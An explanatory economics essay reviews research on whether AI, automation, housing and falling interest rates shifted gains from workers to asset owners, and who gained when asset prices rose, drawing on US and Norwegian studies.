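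New technology does not always help existing shareholders. In *Left Behind* (2020), Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou and Noah Stoffman argue that inventors and founders keep part of the gain from innovation, because nobody can buy shares in ideas that people have not had yet. New companies also take business from old ones. Someone who owned shares in every company before a wave of innovation could therefore own a smaller part of the economy afterward.

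In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) estimated how many of each company's tasks generative AI could affect, based on its employees' jobs. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed companies gained about 5% more than shares in the least exposed. The gap was larger for companies that held a lot of data, and it was separate from any effect on companies that sell AI products. An earlier version of the paper, by Eisfeldt, Schubert and their co-authors, reports that exposed companies later moved their hiring away from exposed occupations, where pay fell relative to other occupations.

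A small cut in labour costs can raise a company's share price by 5%. For example, if a company pays 60 in wages and earns 10 in profit, and its share price is a fixed multiple of profit, a 5% rise requires an extra 0.5 of lasting profit, which is less than 1% of its wage bill. Investors may therefore have expected only small cuts in labour costs, with companies keeping most of the benefit.

This is the best evidence of a direct link from automation to share prices, because investors reacted to a technology within days. But it compares companies with each other, so if exposed companies rose while the others fell, owners as a group may have gained little. The same is true of the robot studies, where firms that automated took business from rivals. Two weeks of trading also reflect what investors hoped for. The later changes in hiring and pay support the idea that investors expected AI to replace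 labour, but AI had spread quickly by then and other changes could have affected the same occupations. Eisfeldt and Schubert (2024), in *AI and Finance*, report effects of widely varying size on companies in every industry.

### The AI share boom

AI companies' share prices have since risen far more than 5%. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, and the shares of several companies closely tied to AI rose much more, according to *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026). No published work seems to separate how much of the rise since 2023 came from profits that AI companies have already made and how much from profits that investors expect. The available evidence covers either the whole market or a few companies.

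*Profits, Payouts and Equity Prices, Part 1*, by the economist J. W. Mason, breaks down the value of shares across the whole market into companies' output, profits, payments to shareholders and the price investors pay for each dollar of those payments. In early 2026, shares in American companies outside finance were worth 2.3 times GDP, compared with 1.6 times at the peak of the dot-com boom. Higher profits account for about half of the gap between the early 2026 level and the average since the Second World War, higher payouts from those profits for almost a fifth, and a higher price per dollar of payouts for about a third.

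Over the past twenty years, by contrast, nearly all the variation in share values came from changes in the price investors paid per dollar of profits or payouts. Profits and payouts had made most of their gains before then. Payments to shareholders are about the same share of GDP as ten years ago, but shares are worth 60% more relative to GDP. Mason finds that over the last two years, share values rose sharply while profits held steady and payouts fell. The recent rise across the market therefore mostly reflects investors' expectations of future profits or their willingness to accept lower returns.

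This seems to contradict Atkeson and colleagues, who find that cash flow explains the boom of the last two decades, but the two calculations differ in two ways. Mason subtracts new share issues from payments to shareholders, while Atkeson and colleagues measure the cash that companies generate before they raise or return money. And if investors pay more today because they expect large profits later, Mason counts the increase as a change in valuation, while Atkeson and colleagues attribute most of it to expected cash flow. Neither calculation can show whether investors' expectations are correct.

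Chip designers' profits have grown with their sales, but the valuations of companies that develop AI models depend much more on earnings in the distant future. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) uses a valuation model to work out what OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn to justify their reported valuations. About three quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would generate after the tenth year. In the main case, investors require a 15% return and the companies eventually turn a quarter of their revenue into cash. Each would then need yearly revenue of 1.3 to 1.5 trillion dollars by the tenth year, far more than either earns now.

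If investors require a 10% return instead of 15%, and the companies turn 40% of revenue into cash, the revenue the companies need falls by almost three quarters, to between 350 and 390 billion dollars. The lower discount rate has the larger effect of the two changes. A dollar that arrives in eleven years is worth 21 cents today at 15%, and 35 cents at 10%. Investors can therefore pay the same share price because they expect very large profits, or because they expect smaller ones and will accept a lower return.

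Early losses further increase the revenue a company needs later. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported a private presentation that projected 278 billion dollars of negative cash flow at OpenAI between 2026 and 2030. With losses of that size in the first five years, the company would need 1.6 trillion dollars of revenue in the tenth year.

The profits AI suppliers have already made partly depend on the same expectations. Suppose a company spends 100 on chips. The chip designer has costs of 40 and immediately reports a profit of 60. The buyer spreads the cost over five years and reports an expense of 20 a year. In the first year, their combined profit rises by 40, even if no customer has paid for any AI service. If customers never do, the two companies lose 40 between them over the five years. Mason makes the related point that heavy investment raises profits across the economy even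 when the investing companies earn little.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest about 765 billion dollars in AI in 2026 and 1.6 trillion a year by 2031. Whether that spending turns into lasting profit depends on depreciation, energy costs, competition and how many customers adopt AI. Suppliers' current profits would shrink if these companies stopped investing, so counting them as profits "already made" overstates how secure they are.

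Customers will pay AI companies trillions of dollars a year only if AI saves them money, much of it on wages, or lets them sell more. To the extent that investors are betting on lower wage bills, share prices have risen before most of the affected workers have lost any pay, and the effect on the labour share will come later. If competition instead makes AI cheap, as Barr thought it might, shares that rose because investors expected those profits will fall.

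## Whether housing absorbed workers' gains

If housing absorbed workers' gains, rents must have taken a larger share of the economy's income and risen most where productivity and pay rose. Rising house prices alone do not show this, because prices can double when buyers accept a lower return, and a tenant whose rent stays the same then loses nothing.

### Housing's part of owners' income

Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, separated housing from the rest of the economy in the G7 countries' national accounts for 1948 to 2010. He took the income from private production and subtracted depreciation and production taxes, which go to neither workers nor owners. He left out government, whose net capital income is zero by the rules of the accounts. For the self-employed outside housing, he assumed the same split between labor and capital income as in companies.

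Across the seven countries, owners' net share fell until the mid-1970s and then climbed back. Housing's part of it grew from roughly 3% of private income in 1950 to nearly 10%, while the part from everything else ended the period slightly lower than it began. The whole long-run increase therefore came from housing. The American figures, averaged by decade, show the same pattern on a smaller scale:

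| Share of American private income after depreciation | 1950s | 1970s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of housing | 5.3% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| All other owners | 22.0% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Workers | 72.7% | 75.8% | 72.4% |

Between the 1950s and the 2000s, housing's share rose 2.9 points and other owners' share fell 2.6, so workers ended almost where they started. Measured from the 1970s, when owners' share was unusually low, workers lost 3.4 points, 2.5 of them to housing. Factory robots and office software should have raised other owners' share, but it recovered by less than a point over that period.

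Outside housing, owners' share of corporate income in the average G7 country rose from 17.7% in 1975 to 23.6% in 1988, which cut pay growth by slightly more than half a percentage point a year. But over the full 62 years, changes in the corporate share moved pay growth by only about 0.03 points a year.

Firms' purchases of buildings and machines don't explain the recovery outside housing. Rognlie points out that the value of capital relative to income was highest in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when owners' share of income was near its lowest. He divided American owners' income into two parts, a return on equipment, structures and land, and a remainder. The remainder accounted for most of the movement, both up and down. He interprets the remainder as markups, but like Barkai's pure profit, it is what is left after subtracting the other items.

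His figures for the G7 end in 2010 and those for American companies end in 2013. The American labour share has since fallen again, and profit has offset much more of that fall than rent has, so his result should not be applied to the last few years.

### Rent that owners pay themselves

Much of the housing income in these figures is imputed rent, which homeowners don't receive in cash. Rognlie accepts that it is partly a reward for owners' work on their homes, which would make it closer to self-employment income than to profit. Statisticians also estimate it from what tenants pay for similar homes. Where governments once held tenants' rents down and later let them rise, the accounts can therefore show a jump in homeowners' income that reflects the old controls. Rognlie argues that these problems inflate the level of housing income more than its growth. Home ownership spread, but not nearly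 enough to triple housing income.

*Housing Prices, Mortgage Interest Rates and the Rising Share of Capital Income* (La Cava, 2016), a follow-up paper for Australia's central bank, examines who in the United States received the extra housing income and where. Housing's net income grew from 3.9% of the economy's net income in 1980 to 6.4% in 2014. The part credited to homeowners rose from 3.1% to 4.9%, so the landlords' part rose from about 0.8% to 1.5%. The landlords' gain of roughly 0.7% of national income is the only part of the increase that tenants paid in cash, and it is small compared with the fall in the official labour share.

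Homeowners did receive some actual money, but it came from cheaper mortgages. Net mortgage interest fell from 3.6% to 2.3% of the economy's net income, and by La Cava's calculation, homeowners' income after interest rose from 0.2% to 2.9%. Lenders and the savers who fund them received a smaller share of income as interest.

Total spending on housing, counting both actual and imputed rent, rose from 10.0% of net income to 12.3%. La Cava finds that housing's share of the economy, adjusted for prices, fell slightly after 1980, so higher rents relative to other prices explain more than all of the increase. Workers receive about 70% of net income, so if they had paid the entire increase, it would have cost them a little over 3% of their pay. On the Economic Policy Institute's figures, net productivity grew by about 72% between 1973 and 2014, so the rise in housing spending was, on average, too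 small to have absorbed most of that growth.

The growth of housing's share of income differed sharply between states. La Cava split the states into two halves by how readily builders add homes when prices rise. In the half where building is easy, housing income has stayed at about 3% of national output for fifty years. In the other half, it rose from around 5% to 7%. It grew most along the eastern seaboard, but in ten states, including Michigan and Iowa, housing's share of the state economy fell after 1980.

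### Land prices since 1870

Knoll, Schularick and Steger, in *No Price Like Home*, assembled house prices for 14 rich countries, in most cases back to the nineteenth century. After inflation, houses in the 1960s cost on average not much more than they had on the eve of the First World War. Prices then rose sharply, and by 2012 real prices were 3.3 times their 1950 level.

A house is a building on a plot, so Knoll and colleagues asked how much of the increase came from each. Good records of land prices are scarce, but building costs are easier to find, and they treat the price of a house as a weighted product of the two:

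growth in house price = (growth in land price)^a × (growth in building cost)^(1 − a)

Here a is land's share of a home's value, set at one half. Building costs rose to 1.5 times their 1950 level by 2012. For house prices to have reached 3.3 times their 1950 level, land prices must have reached about 7.5 times theirs. In logarithms, land then accounts for 0.5 × ln(7.5) ÷ ln(3.3), or 84% of the increase. Land accounts for 76% if its share is a quarter and 92% if its share is three quarters. The figure for the United States is 89%.

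Land's value is estimated as the part of a home's price that building costs don't explain, so it can include permit fees and sales taxes. Knoll and colleagues compared their inferred land prices with actual ones in the four countries where they could, and the two moved closely together. The assumption that land's share of home value is fixed is harder to defend, since that share rose from 13% in 1950 to 38% by 2010 in the United States. If builders could easily put more building on less land, as studies of properties in Chicago and Pittsburgh's county suggest, the share should have fallen as land became more expensive. But most homes stand on plots laid out decades ago, so their owners can do little to use less land, however expensive it gets.

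Residential land prices were flat before 1950, which is evidence against the view that landowners always collect the gains from progress. Incomes grew strongly between 1870 and 1913, but land prices did not rise with them. A likely reason is that railways and trams kept bringing new land within reach of the cities, which fits George's own exception for places with plenty of land just below the margin. The postwar record also differs a good deal between countries with access to the same machines. Since 1870, house prices have risen by about 2% a year in Australia and Canada and by 0.4% a year in Germany, which has far more robots than the United States.

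Knoll and colleagues' data also can't show whether land prices rose because land earned more rent or because buyers paid more for the same rent. Distinguishing the two would require evidence on rents and wages in the same places.

### When a city becomes more productive

Hornbeck and Moretti come closest to testing the land view directly. They used census records of individual plants to measure how much total factor productivity in manufacturing grew between 1980 and 1990 in 193 American metropolitan areas, then followed jobs, earnings, rents and house prices there to 2000 and 2010.

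Productivity and rents can rise together because of something else, such as a new airport that attracts both firms and residents. The researchers therefore used four methods to predict each city's productivity growth from factors outside the city. The first combined the industries a city had in 1980 with how fast those industries improved in other cities. The second used patents in the technologies that mattered to local industry. The third used the growth of other rich countries' exports in those industries. The fourth used the industries' stock-market returns over the decade, which investors could hardly have foreseen in 1980. Predicted growth is highest in Richmond, Atlantic City and Raleigh-Durham under the first method, and in Greenville, Charlotte and Greensboro under the fourth. The four methods still give similar answers, which makes it less likely that some peculiarity of one group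 of cities produced the result.

For each 1% of extra productivity, a city had 4.2% more jobs by 2000, mostly because people moved in. Earnings were 1.45% higher, rents 1.47% higher and house prices 2.46% higher. Rents rose about as much as earnings, but tenants spend only about a third of their budget on housing. Other local prices, such as those of restaurant meals and haircuts, also rise by about 0.35% for each 1% increase in rents. Together, housing and other local prices add 0.56% to the cost of living for each 1% increase in rents, so a tenant's purchasing power grew by roughly 0.6% (1.45 − 0.56 × 1.47). Higher living costs offset 57% of the earnings gain. Hornbeck and Moretti describe this share as "roughly two-thirds", a little higher than their estimates imply.

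Workers who had bought their homes before the boom kept far more of their gains, between 1.1% and 1.6% depending on how one counts the rise in home values.

In the first version of *Who Benefits From Productivity Growth?*, Hornbeck and Moretti (2018) wrote that higher living costs largely offset renters' gains. In the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2024, they reported that local workers benefit even after subtracting housing costs. The 2019 estimates are consistent with both findings, because a tenant who loses 57% of a raise has lost most of it but is still better off. The first finding also applies only to renters, while the second covers local workers in general, and about two thirds of the workers in the study owned their homes.

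The larger difference comes from looking at other cities. When Houston's factories improved, the city drew in about 86,000 workers by 2000, some 4,500 of them from Dallas. With fewer workers competing for jobs and homes, pay in Dallas rose a little and rents fell a little. The effect on any one city is tiny, but Hornbeck and Moretti added up all of them. In 2017 dollars, the productivity growth of the 1980s changed the average renter's yearly budget by 2000 as follows:

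| | From growth in own city | From growth in other cities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | +3,823 | +931 | +4,754 |
| Housing costs | +1,286 | −1,059 | +227 |
| Other local costs | +900 | −741 | +159 |
| Left over | +1,636 | +2,731 | +4,367 |

Higher costs offset 57% of the raise within the booming city and about 8% nationwide. Housing costs alone offset about 5% nationwide.

The first column is an estimate from data, while the second is a calculation that depends on assumptions. Hornbeck and Moretti assume that new arrivals came from the same places as migrants in the late 1970s, and that when a city loses 1% of its workers, pay there rises by 0.15% and rents fall by an average of 0.37%. Other assumptions about where people moved from gave similar totals, but the 8% is still much less certain than the 57%.

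When Teresa Fort, an economist at Dartmouth, discussed the paper at a conference, she found the link between productivity and local pay and jobs convincing, but was less sure that demand for labour explained it. Technology can replace workers as well as make them more valuable, so higher productivity need not make firms want more of them (Fort (2019), in *Discussion of Hornbeck and Moretti's Estimating Who Benefits from Productivity Growth*, citing Acemoglu and Restrepo). The usual measure of productivity also rises when firms simply charge more.

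Her point limits what the study can show about automation. The study covers every kind of factory improvement in the 1980s, and on average those improvements raised local pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo found the opposite in the areas most exposed to robots after 1990, where pay grew more slowly than elsewhere. Landlords there had no local raise to collect through higher rents, and with fewer jobs one would expect rents to lag too.

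### What a worker gains by moving

Card, Rothstein and Yi (2025), in *Location, Location, Location*, compared places at a given time. They used records linking American workers to their employers to follow people who changed jobs and cities. About half of the earnings gap between areas reflects the skills of the people who live there. The rest is a pay premium that comes with the place, and housing costs at least offset it. In the earlier working paper, Card and colleagues concluded that people who move to larger areas can afford no more, after paying for housing, than they could before.

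The extra pay in high-wage cities ends up with whoever owns the housing, which seems to strongly support the land view. But this result describes the gap in pay after rent between cities, and that gap can be zero while workers everywhere get richer. Suppose a tenant in one city earns 100 and pays 30 in rent, and a tenant in another earns 120 and pays 50. Both have 70 left. If productivity growth then raises each tenant's pay by 10 and rent by 2, both have 78. Moving still gains them nothing, but landlords took only a fifth of the raise. Card and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with Hornbeck and Moretti's national total. It rules out the idea that a worker can come out ahead by moving to a higher-paying city.

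It also does not explain why people stay in places where the extra cost of housing exceeds the pay premium. Some presumably value other things that large cities offer, in which case part of their rent pays for those things.

### Whether building rules are to blame

Most economists who write about expensive cities blame a shortage of homes. Hills, coastlines and planning rules limit building, so growing demand raises prices instead of adding housing. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti, among others, argue that this also lowers national productivity, because workers who can't afford the most productive cities take less productive jobs elsewhere. On this account, the gains went to landowners partly because local governments restricted building.

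Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, dispute the first step of this argument. The standard view depends on the elasticity of housing supply, the percentage by which a city's housing grows when prices rise by 1%. If demand pushes prices up by 10%, a city with an elasticity of 0.5 adds 5% more homes and a city with an elasticity of 2 adds 20%. As incomes grow, cities that economists class as constrained should therefore see large price increases and little building, while other cities should see smaller price increases and more building.

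Louie and colleagues grouped American metropolitan areas by four well-known measures of housing supply constraints: two estimates of supply elasticity, an index of local planning rules, and land's share of home values. Between 2000 and 2020, a given rise in a city's total income was associated with the same growth in house prices, number of homes and population in more and less constrained cities. The same was true of rents, and of the results when they extended the period back to 1980. They estimated an elasticity of about one in both groups. They also studied the spread of remote work after 2019, which raised housing demand much more in some cities than in others for reasons unrelated to local building rules. Prices and building permits again responded about equally in both groups.

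San Francisco is the usual example of a city that restricts building, and Houston of one that allows it freely. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), by Louie and colleagues, compares the two. From 2000 to 2020, San Francisco's house prices rose by 2.4% a year after inflation and its income per person by 2.2%, or about 61% and 55% over the whole period. Houston's prices rose by 1% a year and its income per person by 0.83%, or about 22% and 18%. Prices grew slightly faster than incomes in both cities. If San Francisco's rules had made a large difference to its prices, the gap there should have been much wider than in Houston.

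That comparison has an obvious problem, because a city that builds little may see its average income rise as people with ordinary pay leave and only high earners can afford to come. San Francisco's housing shortage could therefore explain part of its income growth. Salim Furth made a related objection, that a city's total income depends on how easily it can add homes. In *Response to Furth (2025)*, Louie and colleagues argue that the objection is wrong by looking at prices and building together. Whatever causes demand to grow, including richer residents, a city with tight supply should build less for each 1% rise in prices than other cities do, and they find no such difference. The reply defends their main test well, but it is less convincing for the San Francisco example, which uses only prices and incomes.

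Furth also thinks the comparison should cover only very large cities, where the constraints are supposed to matter most. Other evidence mildly supports the standard view. The states La Cava classes as constrained account for all of the growth in housing's share of income. Hornbeck and Moretti found that 1% of extra productivity raised rents by 2.3% in cities where building is hard and by 1.2% where it is easy, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two differ. Louie and colleagues could reply that demand grew faster along the coasts, or that people there were willing to pay more for better homes and locations. In their February 2026 revision, they similarly suggest that demand for quality may have grown differently from demand for more homes.

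Their finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They accept that building more homes lowers prices, and that strict rules can matter a great deal in a particular suburb or neighbourhood. The four measures may also be poor, in which case there could be real differences between cities that nobody has yet measured well. The study still undermines confident claims that landowners captured the gains in some cities and not in others because of how those cities regulate building.

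### Cheaper borrowing

Lower interest rates are a simpler explanation for expensive houses that requires no gain in productivity. When rates fall, the same rent supports a higher price, so house prices can rise without tenants paying more.

A buyer may not pay more each month either if interest rates fall. A monthly payment of about $1,470 repays a 30-year loan of $200,000 at 8% interest, or $307,000 at 4%. House prices could therefore rise by half relative to pay without mortgage payments taking a larger share of a borrower's income, although the deposit would also rise by half.

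On this reasoning, cheaper borrowing raises house prices without raising rents. In Rognlie's model it even reduces housing's share of income, because a lower return on capital means lower rents for a given stock of homes. La Cava argues that the share rose in practice. High inflation and tight regulation had kept many American households from borrowing in the 1970s, and when both eased, those households wanted more and better housing. Where builders could not keep up, land prices rose and rents eventually followed.

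To test this, La Cava compared states from 1978 to 2012. A fall of one percentage point in mortgage rates was associated with a rise of 0.08 to 0.22 points in housing's share of a state's output. Mortgage rates fell by about 0.17 points a year and the share rose by about 0.074, so the higher estimate would explain half of the rise and the lower one about a fifth. The higher estimate comes from a more demanding test, which removes everything common to all states in a given year, but it is less precise. It relies on small differences in mortgage rates between states, and these may arise partly because lenders charge less where the housing market is already strong.

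In the cities Hornbeck and Moretti studied, house prices rose more where factories had become more productive. Interest rates can't explain that difference, because borrowing costs fell across the whole country. Prices in the more productive cities also rose faster than rents, so buyers there seem to have expected rents to keep growing and paid for some of that growth in advance.

American houses were still expensive relative to rents in late 2026, even though interest rates had risen since 2021. If cheap borrowing had been holding house prices up, higher rates should have pulled them down relative to rents. Buyers may be expecting rates to fall again or rents to catch up with prices. If rents do catch up, tenants will pay for part of the past price increases.

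## Who gained when asset prices rose

If income moved from workers to owners, the effect on people depends on how much the two groups overlap. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, calls a model with only those two classes much too simple, because neither class is uniform. Many workers own a house or a retirement account, and most retired owners used to work. Higher prices also do not help every owner, since someone who never sells still has the same house or dividends as before.

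### Who owns what

The Federal Reserve surveys American families' finances every three years. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), a report on a November speech by Barr, gives the main results for 2025. The wealthiest tenth of households held nearly three quarters of all wealth, and the bottom half held about 2%. The richest 1% held about a third, worth nearly 60 trillion dollars. The median household's wealth was 215,000 dollars, and the threshold for the top 1% was 16.3 million.

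Almost as many families own shares as own a home, but the top tenth of households hold most of the shares. In 2022, 66.1% of families owned their home (ABA Banking Journal), and 58% held shares directly or through funds and retirement accounts (Beren 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*). The median shareholding in the bottom half was only $12,600. In the 2025 survey, the 40% of households between the middle and the top tenth held 17% of publicly traded shares, and housing was a common asset among them. The top tenth must therefore hold roughly four fifths of the shares. ProMarket, a University of Chicago website, reports that the top tenth held more than 90% throughout the postwar period, but that figure probably excludes shares in retirement accounts, which the historical data list separately.

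Suppose 100 dollars a year moves from pay to company profit, and the bottom half of households loses 25 of those dollars, the middle group 40 and the top tenth 35. If the profit goes to shareholders in proportion to what they own, the three groups get back about 2, 17 and 81 dollars. The bottom half and the middle group are each about 23 dollars worse off, and the top tenth is about 46 dollars better off. Most workers get some of the profit through shares they own, but it is less than half of the pay they lose.

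Counting foreign owners lowers that return further, because the survey covers only what American households own. If foreigners held a fifth of American shares, the middle group would get back less than 14 dollars.

Pension funds spread share ownership more widely, but only some pensions pass on a rise in share prices to workers. A worker with a personal retirement account owns the shares in it. A worker with a promised pension, such as half of final salary, receives the same amount whatever the fund earns. The gain goes to the employer or taxpayers, who have to pay less into the fund.

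Owners and workers also differ by age. Households headed by someone aged 75 or older had a median net worth of 504,000 dollars in 2025, the highest of any age group and 37% more than in 2022, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.* Over the same three years, the youngest families' wealth fell, while median wealth in the richest tenth rose by 31% to 3.6 million dollars, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (Rugaber, 2026) reports.

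The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that median family income rose by 7% after inflation, while mean income fell by 6% because income fell among families at the top. The rich still grew richer in those years because their assets rose in price.

### House prices against share prices

Whether rising asset prices widen the wealth gap depends on which assets rise. Kuhn, Schularick and Steins (2019), in *Income and Wealth Inequality in America, 1949-2016*, combined archived household surveys from 1947 to 1977 with the Federal Reserve's modern ones. They found that the typical middle-class family has most of its wealth in a mortgaged house, while rich families own mainly businesses and shares. A housing boom therefore tends to narrow the gap, while a share boom tends to widen it.

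Debt makes the effect of house prices on a family's wealth much stronger. A family with a 200,000-dollar house and a 160,000-dollar mortgage has a 40,000-dollar stake in the house. If the price rises by 20%, that stake doubles to 80,000 dollars, and if the price falls by 20%, that stake falls to zero. A family with 2 million dollars in shares and no debt would need share prices to double for the same percentage gain.

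Between 1971 and 2007, the bottom half's income did not grow after inflation, but its wealth doubled, almost entirely because asset prices rose. Families between the middle and the top tenth fell well behind the top tenth in income but kept roughly the same share of wealth. Gains on housing made up, on paper, for some of the pay growth these families missed.

The house price crash undid much of this. The bottom half lost 15% of its 2007 wealth, mainly because house prices fell, according to VoxEU's *Asset prices and wealth inequality*. The fall in house prices and the quick recovery in share prices produced the largest jump in wealth inequality in postwar American history.

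Kuhn and colleagues suggest that growing housing wealth may have made people less angry about stagnant incomes. But a family that stayed in its house from 1971 to 2007 ended up with the same house and the same pay, so it is not obvious that the family gained anything.

### When a higher price is a gain

Economists disagree about whether owners gain when asset prices rise. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman treat rising asset values as a shift of resources to the wealthy. John Cochrane and Paul Krugman reply that if an asset's price rises but its income doesn't, the owner gains only on paper. Krugman gives the example of landowners in nineteenth-century England. If interest rates had fallen, their estates would have sold for more, but they would have collected the same rents.

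Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues, in *Asset-Price Redistribution*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025, argue that both answers are incomplete. Holding the asset's income fixed, they show that a person's gain depends on what that person sells and buys:

gain = sum over all years of (sales − purchases) × extra price ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years from now

The extra price is the actual price minus what the price would have been if it had only kept pace with the asset's income. The formula gives the amount of cash that would have been worth as much to the person as the change in prices. It is exact for small price changes and approximate for large ones.

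Suppose the houses on a street are identical and each would rent for 15,000 dollars a year. A house costs 300,000 dollars when buyers require a 5% return and 500,000 when they accept 3%. A retiring widow sells her house and moves in with her daughter, a couple buys it as their first home, and a neighbour stays where she is.

| | Change in wealth on paper | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Widow who sells | +200,000 | +200,000 |
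| Couple who buy with savings | 0 | −200,000 |
| Neighbour who stays | +200,000 | 0 |

The people on the street are richer on paper, but the widow's gain is exactly the couple's loss. The neighbour could sell her house for 500,000 dollars, but she would then have to pay 15,000 a year in rent or 500,000 for a similar house. If she later moves somewhere smaller, she will gain from the difference in price.

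The fall in interest rates that raised the price also lowered what people pay on loans and earn on savings. If the couple borrowed the whole price and never repaid it, they would pay 15,000 dollars a year in interest either way (5% of 300,000 or 3% of 500,000) and lose nothing. Real buyers lose because they put in savings and repay the loan, and together these must now cover 200,000 dollars more. The widow gains only if she spends some of the principal. If she lived on the interest alone, she would get 15,000 a year in both cases. If she spends the whole sum over twenty years, she can spend about 33,600 a year instead of 24,100.

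Inheritance widens the difference between families. Someone who inherits a house and lives in it is no better off when prices rise, but someone of the same age who inherits nothing has to pay more to buy. Owners who stay put can benefit a little if a more valuable house lets them borrow at a lower interest rate. In Norway, mortgage rates are only about 0.2 percentage points higher for people who have borrowed the full value of their home than for those who owe almost nothing.

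### When profits rise

The result changes if the price rises because the asset earns more. Suppose a block of shares goes from 300,000 to 500,000 dollars because its yearly profit has grown from 15,000 to 25,000, and investors still require a 5% return. Someone who keeps the shares receives an extra 10,000 dollars a year. Someone who sells receives the value of that extra income at once, as a 200,000 dollar gain. The buyer breaks even, because the extra income is worth the higher price.

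If the extra profit came from paying workers less, the workers lose, and if it came from raising prices, customers do. If it came from growth in output, perhaps nobody loses.

For houses, the equivalent is a rise in rents. Landlords gain and tenants lose, while homeowners who stay are protected from the increase because they pay the rent to themselves.

American shares rose for both reasons. Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson estimate that the income shift and economic growth together explain about two thirds of the rise in share values from 1989 to 2017. That would mean about two thirds of the rise helped everyone who held shares, and the rest helped sellers at the expense of buyers. If only extra cash counts, and not the greater safety of higher profits, the part that helped all shareholders falls to about half.

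### Norway, 1994 to 2019

Measuring these gains requires records of who bought and sold, which Norway has for its whole population. Fagereng and colleagues used tax and property registers covering everyone who was an adult at some point between 1994 and 2019. They included people's purchases, sales and debts through companies they owned. They then compared actual prices with what houses and shares would have cost if the ratios of house prices to rents and share prices to company earnings had stayed at their mid-1990s levels.

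Housing redistributed the most money because its valuation changed most. The yearly rent on a house as a share of its price fell by 5.7 percentage points on average, while mortgage rates fell by 2.5 points and the equivalent yield on shares by 0.7. The average person gained about $10,000 (at 2011 prices), but the person at the 1st percentile lost $185,000 and the person at the 99th gained $273,000.

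| Age at the end of 1993 | Average gain, main estimate | Average gain, refined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | −$12,600 | −$4,300 |
| 20 to 40 | +$25,400 | +$42,800 |
| 40 to 60 | +$25,300 | +$39,300 |
| 60 to 80 | +$10,600 | +$10,900 |

The youngest group lost because they had to buy homes at higher prices, and cheaper mortgages made up for only part of the cost. Refining the estimate to allow for uncertain pay, borrowing limits, the size of the price changes and trades after 2019 shrinks their estimated loss by two thirds, so the direction of the transfer is better established than its size.

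The transfer from poor to rich is less clear. Fagereng and colleagues ranked people by wealth within their age group, counting future pay and government benefits as wealth. The top 1% gained $73,000 on average, while people near the bottom gained little or nothing. But as a share of total wealth, everyone from the 20th to the 80th percentile gained about the same, roughly 1.8%, compared with 3.1% for the top 1%. The gap in dollars therefore mostly reflects existing differences in wealth. The very richest gained more relative to their wealth because they were net sellers of shares.

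Paper gains were far larger. The assets of the top 1% rose in value by 44.5% of their total wealth, about fourteen times their gain by the formula. The people with the largest paper gains were often not those who gained most by the formula, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.19.

Norwegian households as a group gained mainly at the expense of their own government. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's savings mostly abroad, kept buying assets as prices rose. The government will therefore have less to spend on pensions and services, and Fagereng and colleagues note that the young may bear that cost as well.

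The Norwegian figures do not apply directly to the United States. More than 90% of Norwegian mortgages have adjustable rates, so borrowers benefited automatically when rates fell, while many Americans have to take out a new loan to benefit. Share valuations also rose more in the United States, so shares probably account for more of the transfer there.

### Falling rates and future pay

American researchers lack transaction records of this kind. In *Financial and Total Wealth Inequality with Declining Interest Rates*, Greenwald, Leombroni and colleagues (2021) instead used the Federal Reserve's surveys to estimate how sensitive each household's assets were to interest rates. They measured this by duration, the average time until an asset pays out, with each payment weighted by its value today. A one-percentage-point fall in interest rates raises the price of an asset with a 30-year duration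 by roughly 30%. Rich households own shares and private businesses, which have longer durations than the bank deposits, cars and homes that poorer households mostly own.

The wealthiest tenth's share of American financial wealth, including homes, rose from 62.4% in 1983 to 70.8% in 2019. In a 2023 draft, Greenwald, Leombroni and colleagues put the actual path of interest rates into a model of how households earn, save and retire. In the model, falling rates alone accounted for 95% of the increase. This figure depends on modelling choices, and in a 2022 draft it was 75%. When they added the rise in income inequality, the model produced an increase 50% larger than the real one, so the 95% is not evidence that other causes were unimportant.

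They also asked what happened to total wealth, which is financial wealth plus the present value of future pay. Lower interest rates raise the value of future pay just as they raise share prices. Forty years of pay at 50,000 dollars a year is worth about 858,000 dollars today at an interest rate of 5% and 1,368,000 at 2%. Young workers have little financial wealth but many years of pay ahead, so inequality in total wealth rose much less than inequality in financial wealth.

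This does not make young workers better off, because their yearly pay is the same and saving has become harder. A worker who wants 30,000 dollars a year for twenty years of retirement must save about 3,100 dollars a year for forty years if savings earn 5%, and about 8,100 if they earn 2%. The extra 5,000 dollars is a tenth of the worker's pay.

Greenwald, Leombroni and colleagues calculated how much wealth each household would have needed to afford the spending it had planned before interest rates fell. For every household to have that much, the top tenth's share of financial wealth would have had to fall by 1.5 percentage points, but in their model it rose by 7.9. Americans born from the 1920s to the 1940s gained because they had already built up most of their wealth when rates began to fall. People born in the 1960s or later generally lost, and those born in the 2000s lost more than 8%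 of what they could otherwise have spent over their lives.

Norwegians born between about 1953 and 1973 gained, so the two studies reach conflicting results for some of the same generation. This is probably partly because many of these Norwegians had bought homes before prices took off and then paid less and less interest on their mortgages. The American calculation also isolates the effect of interest rates, while the Norwegian one counts changes in valuation from any cause.

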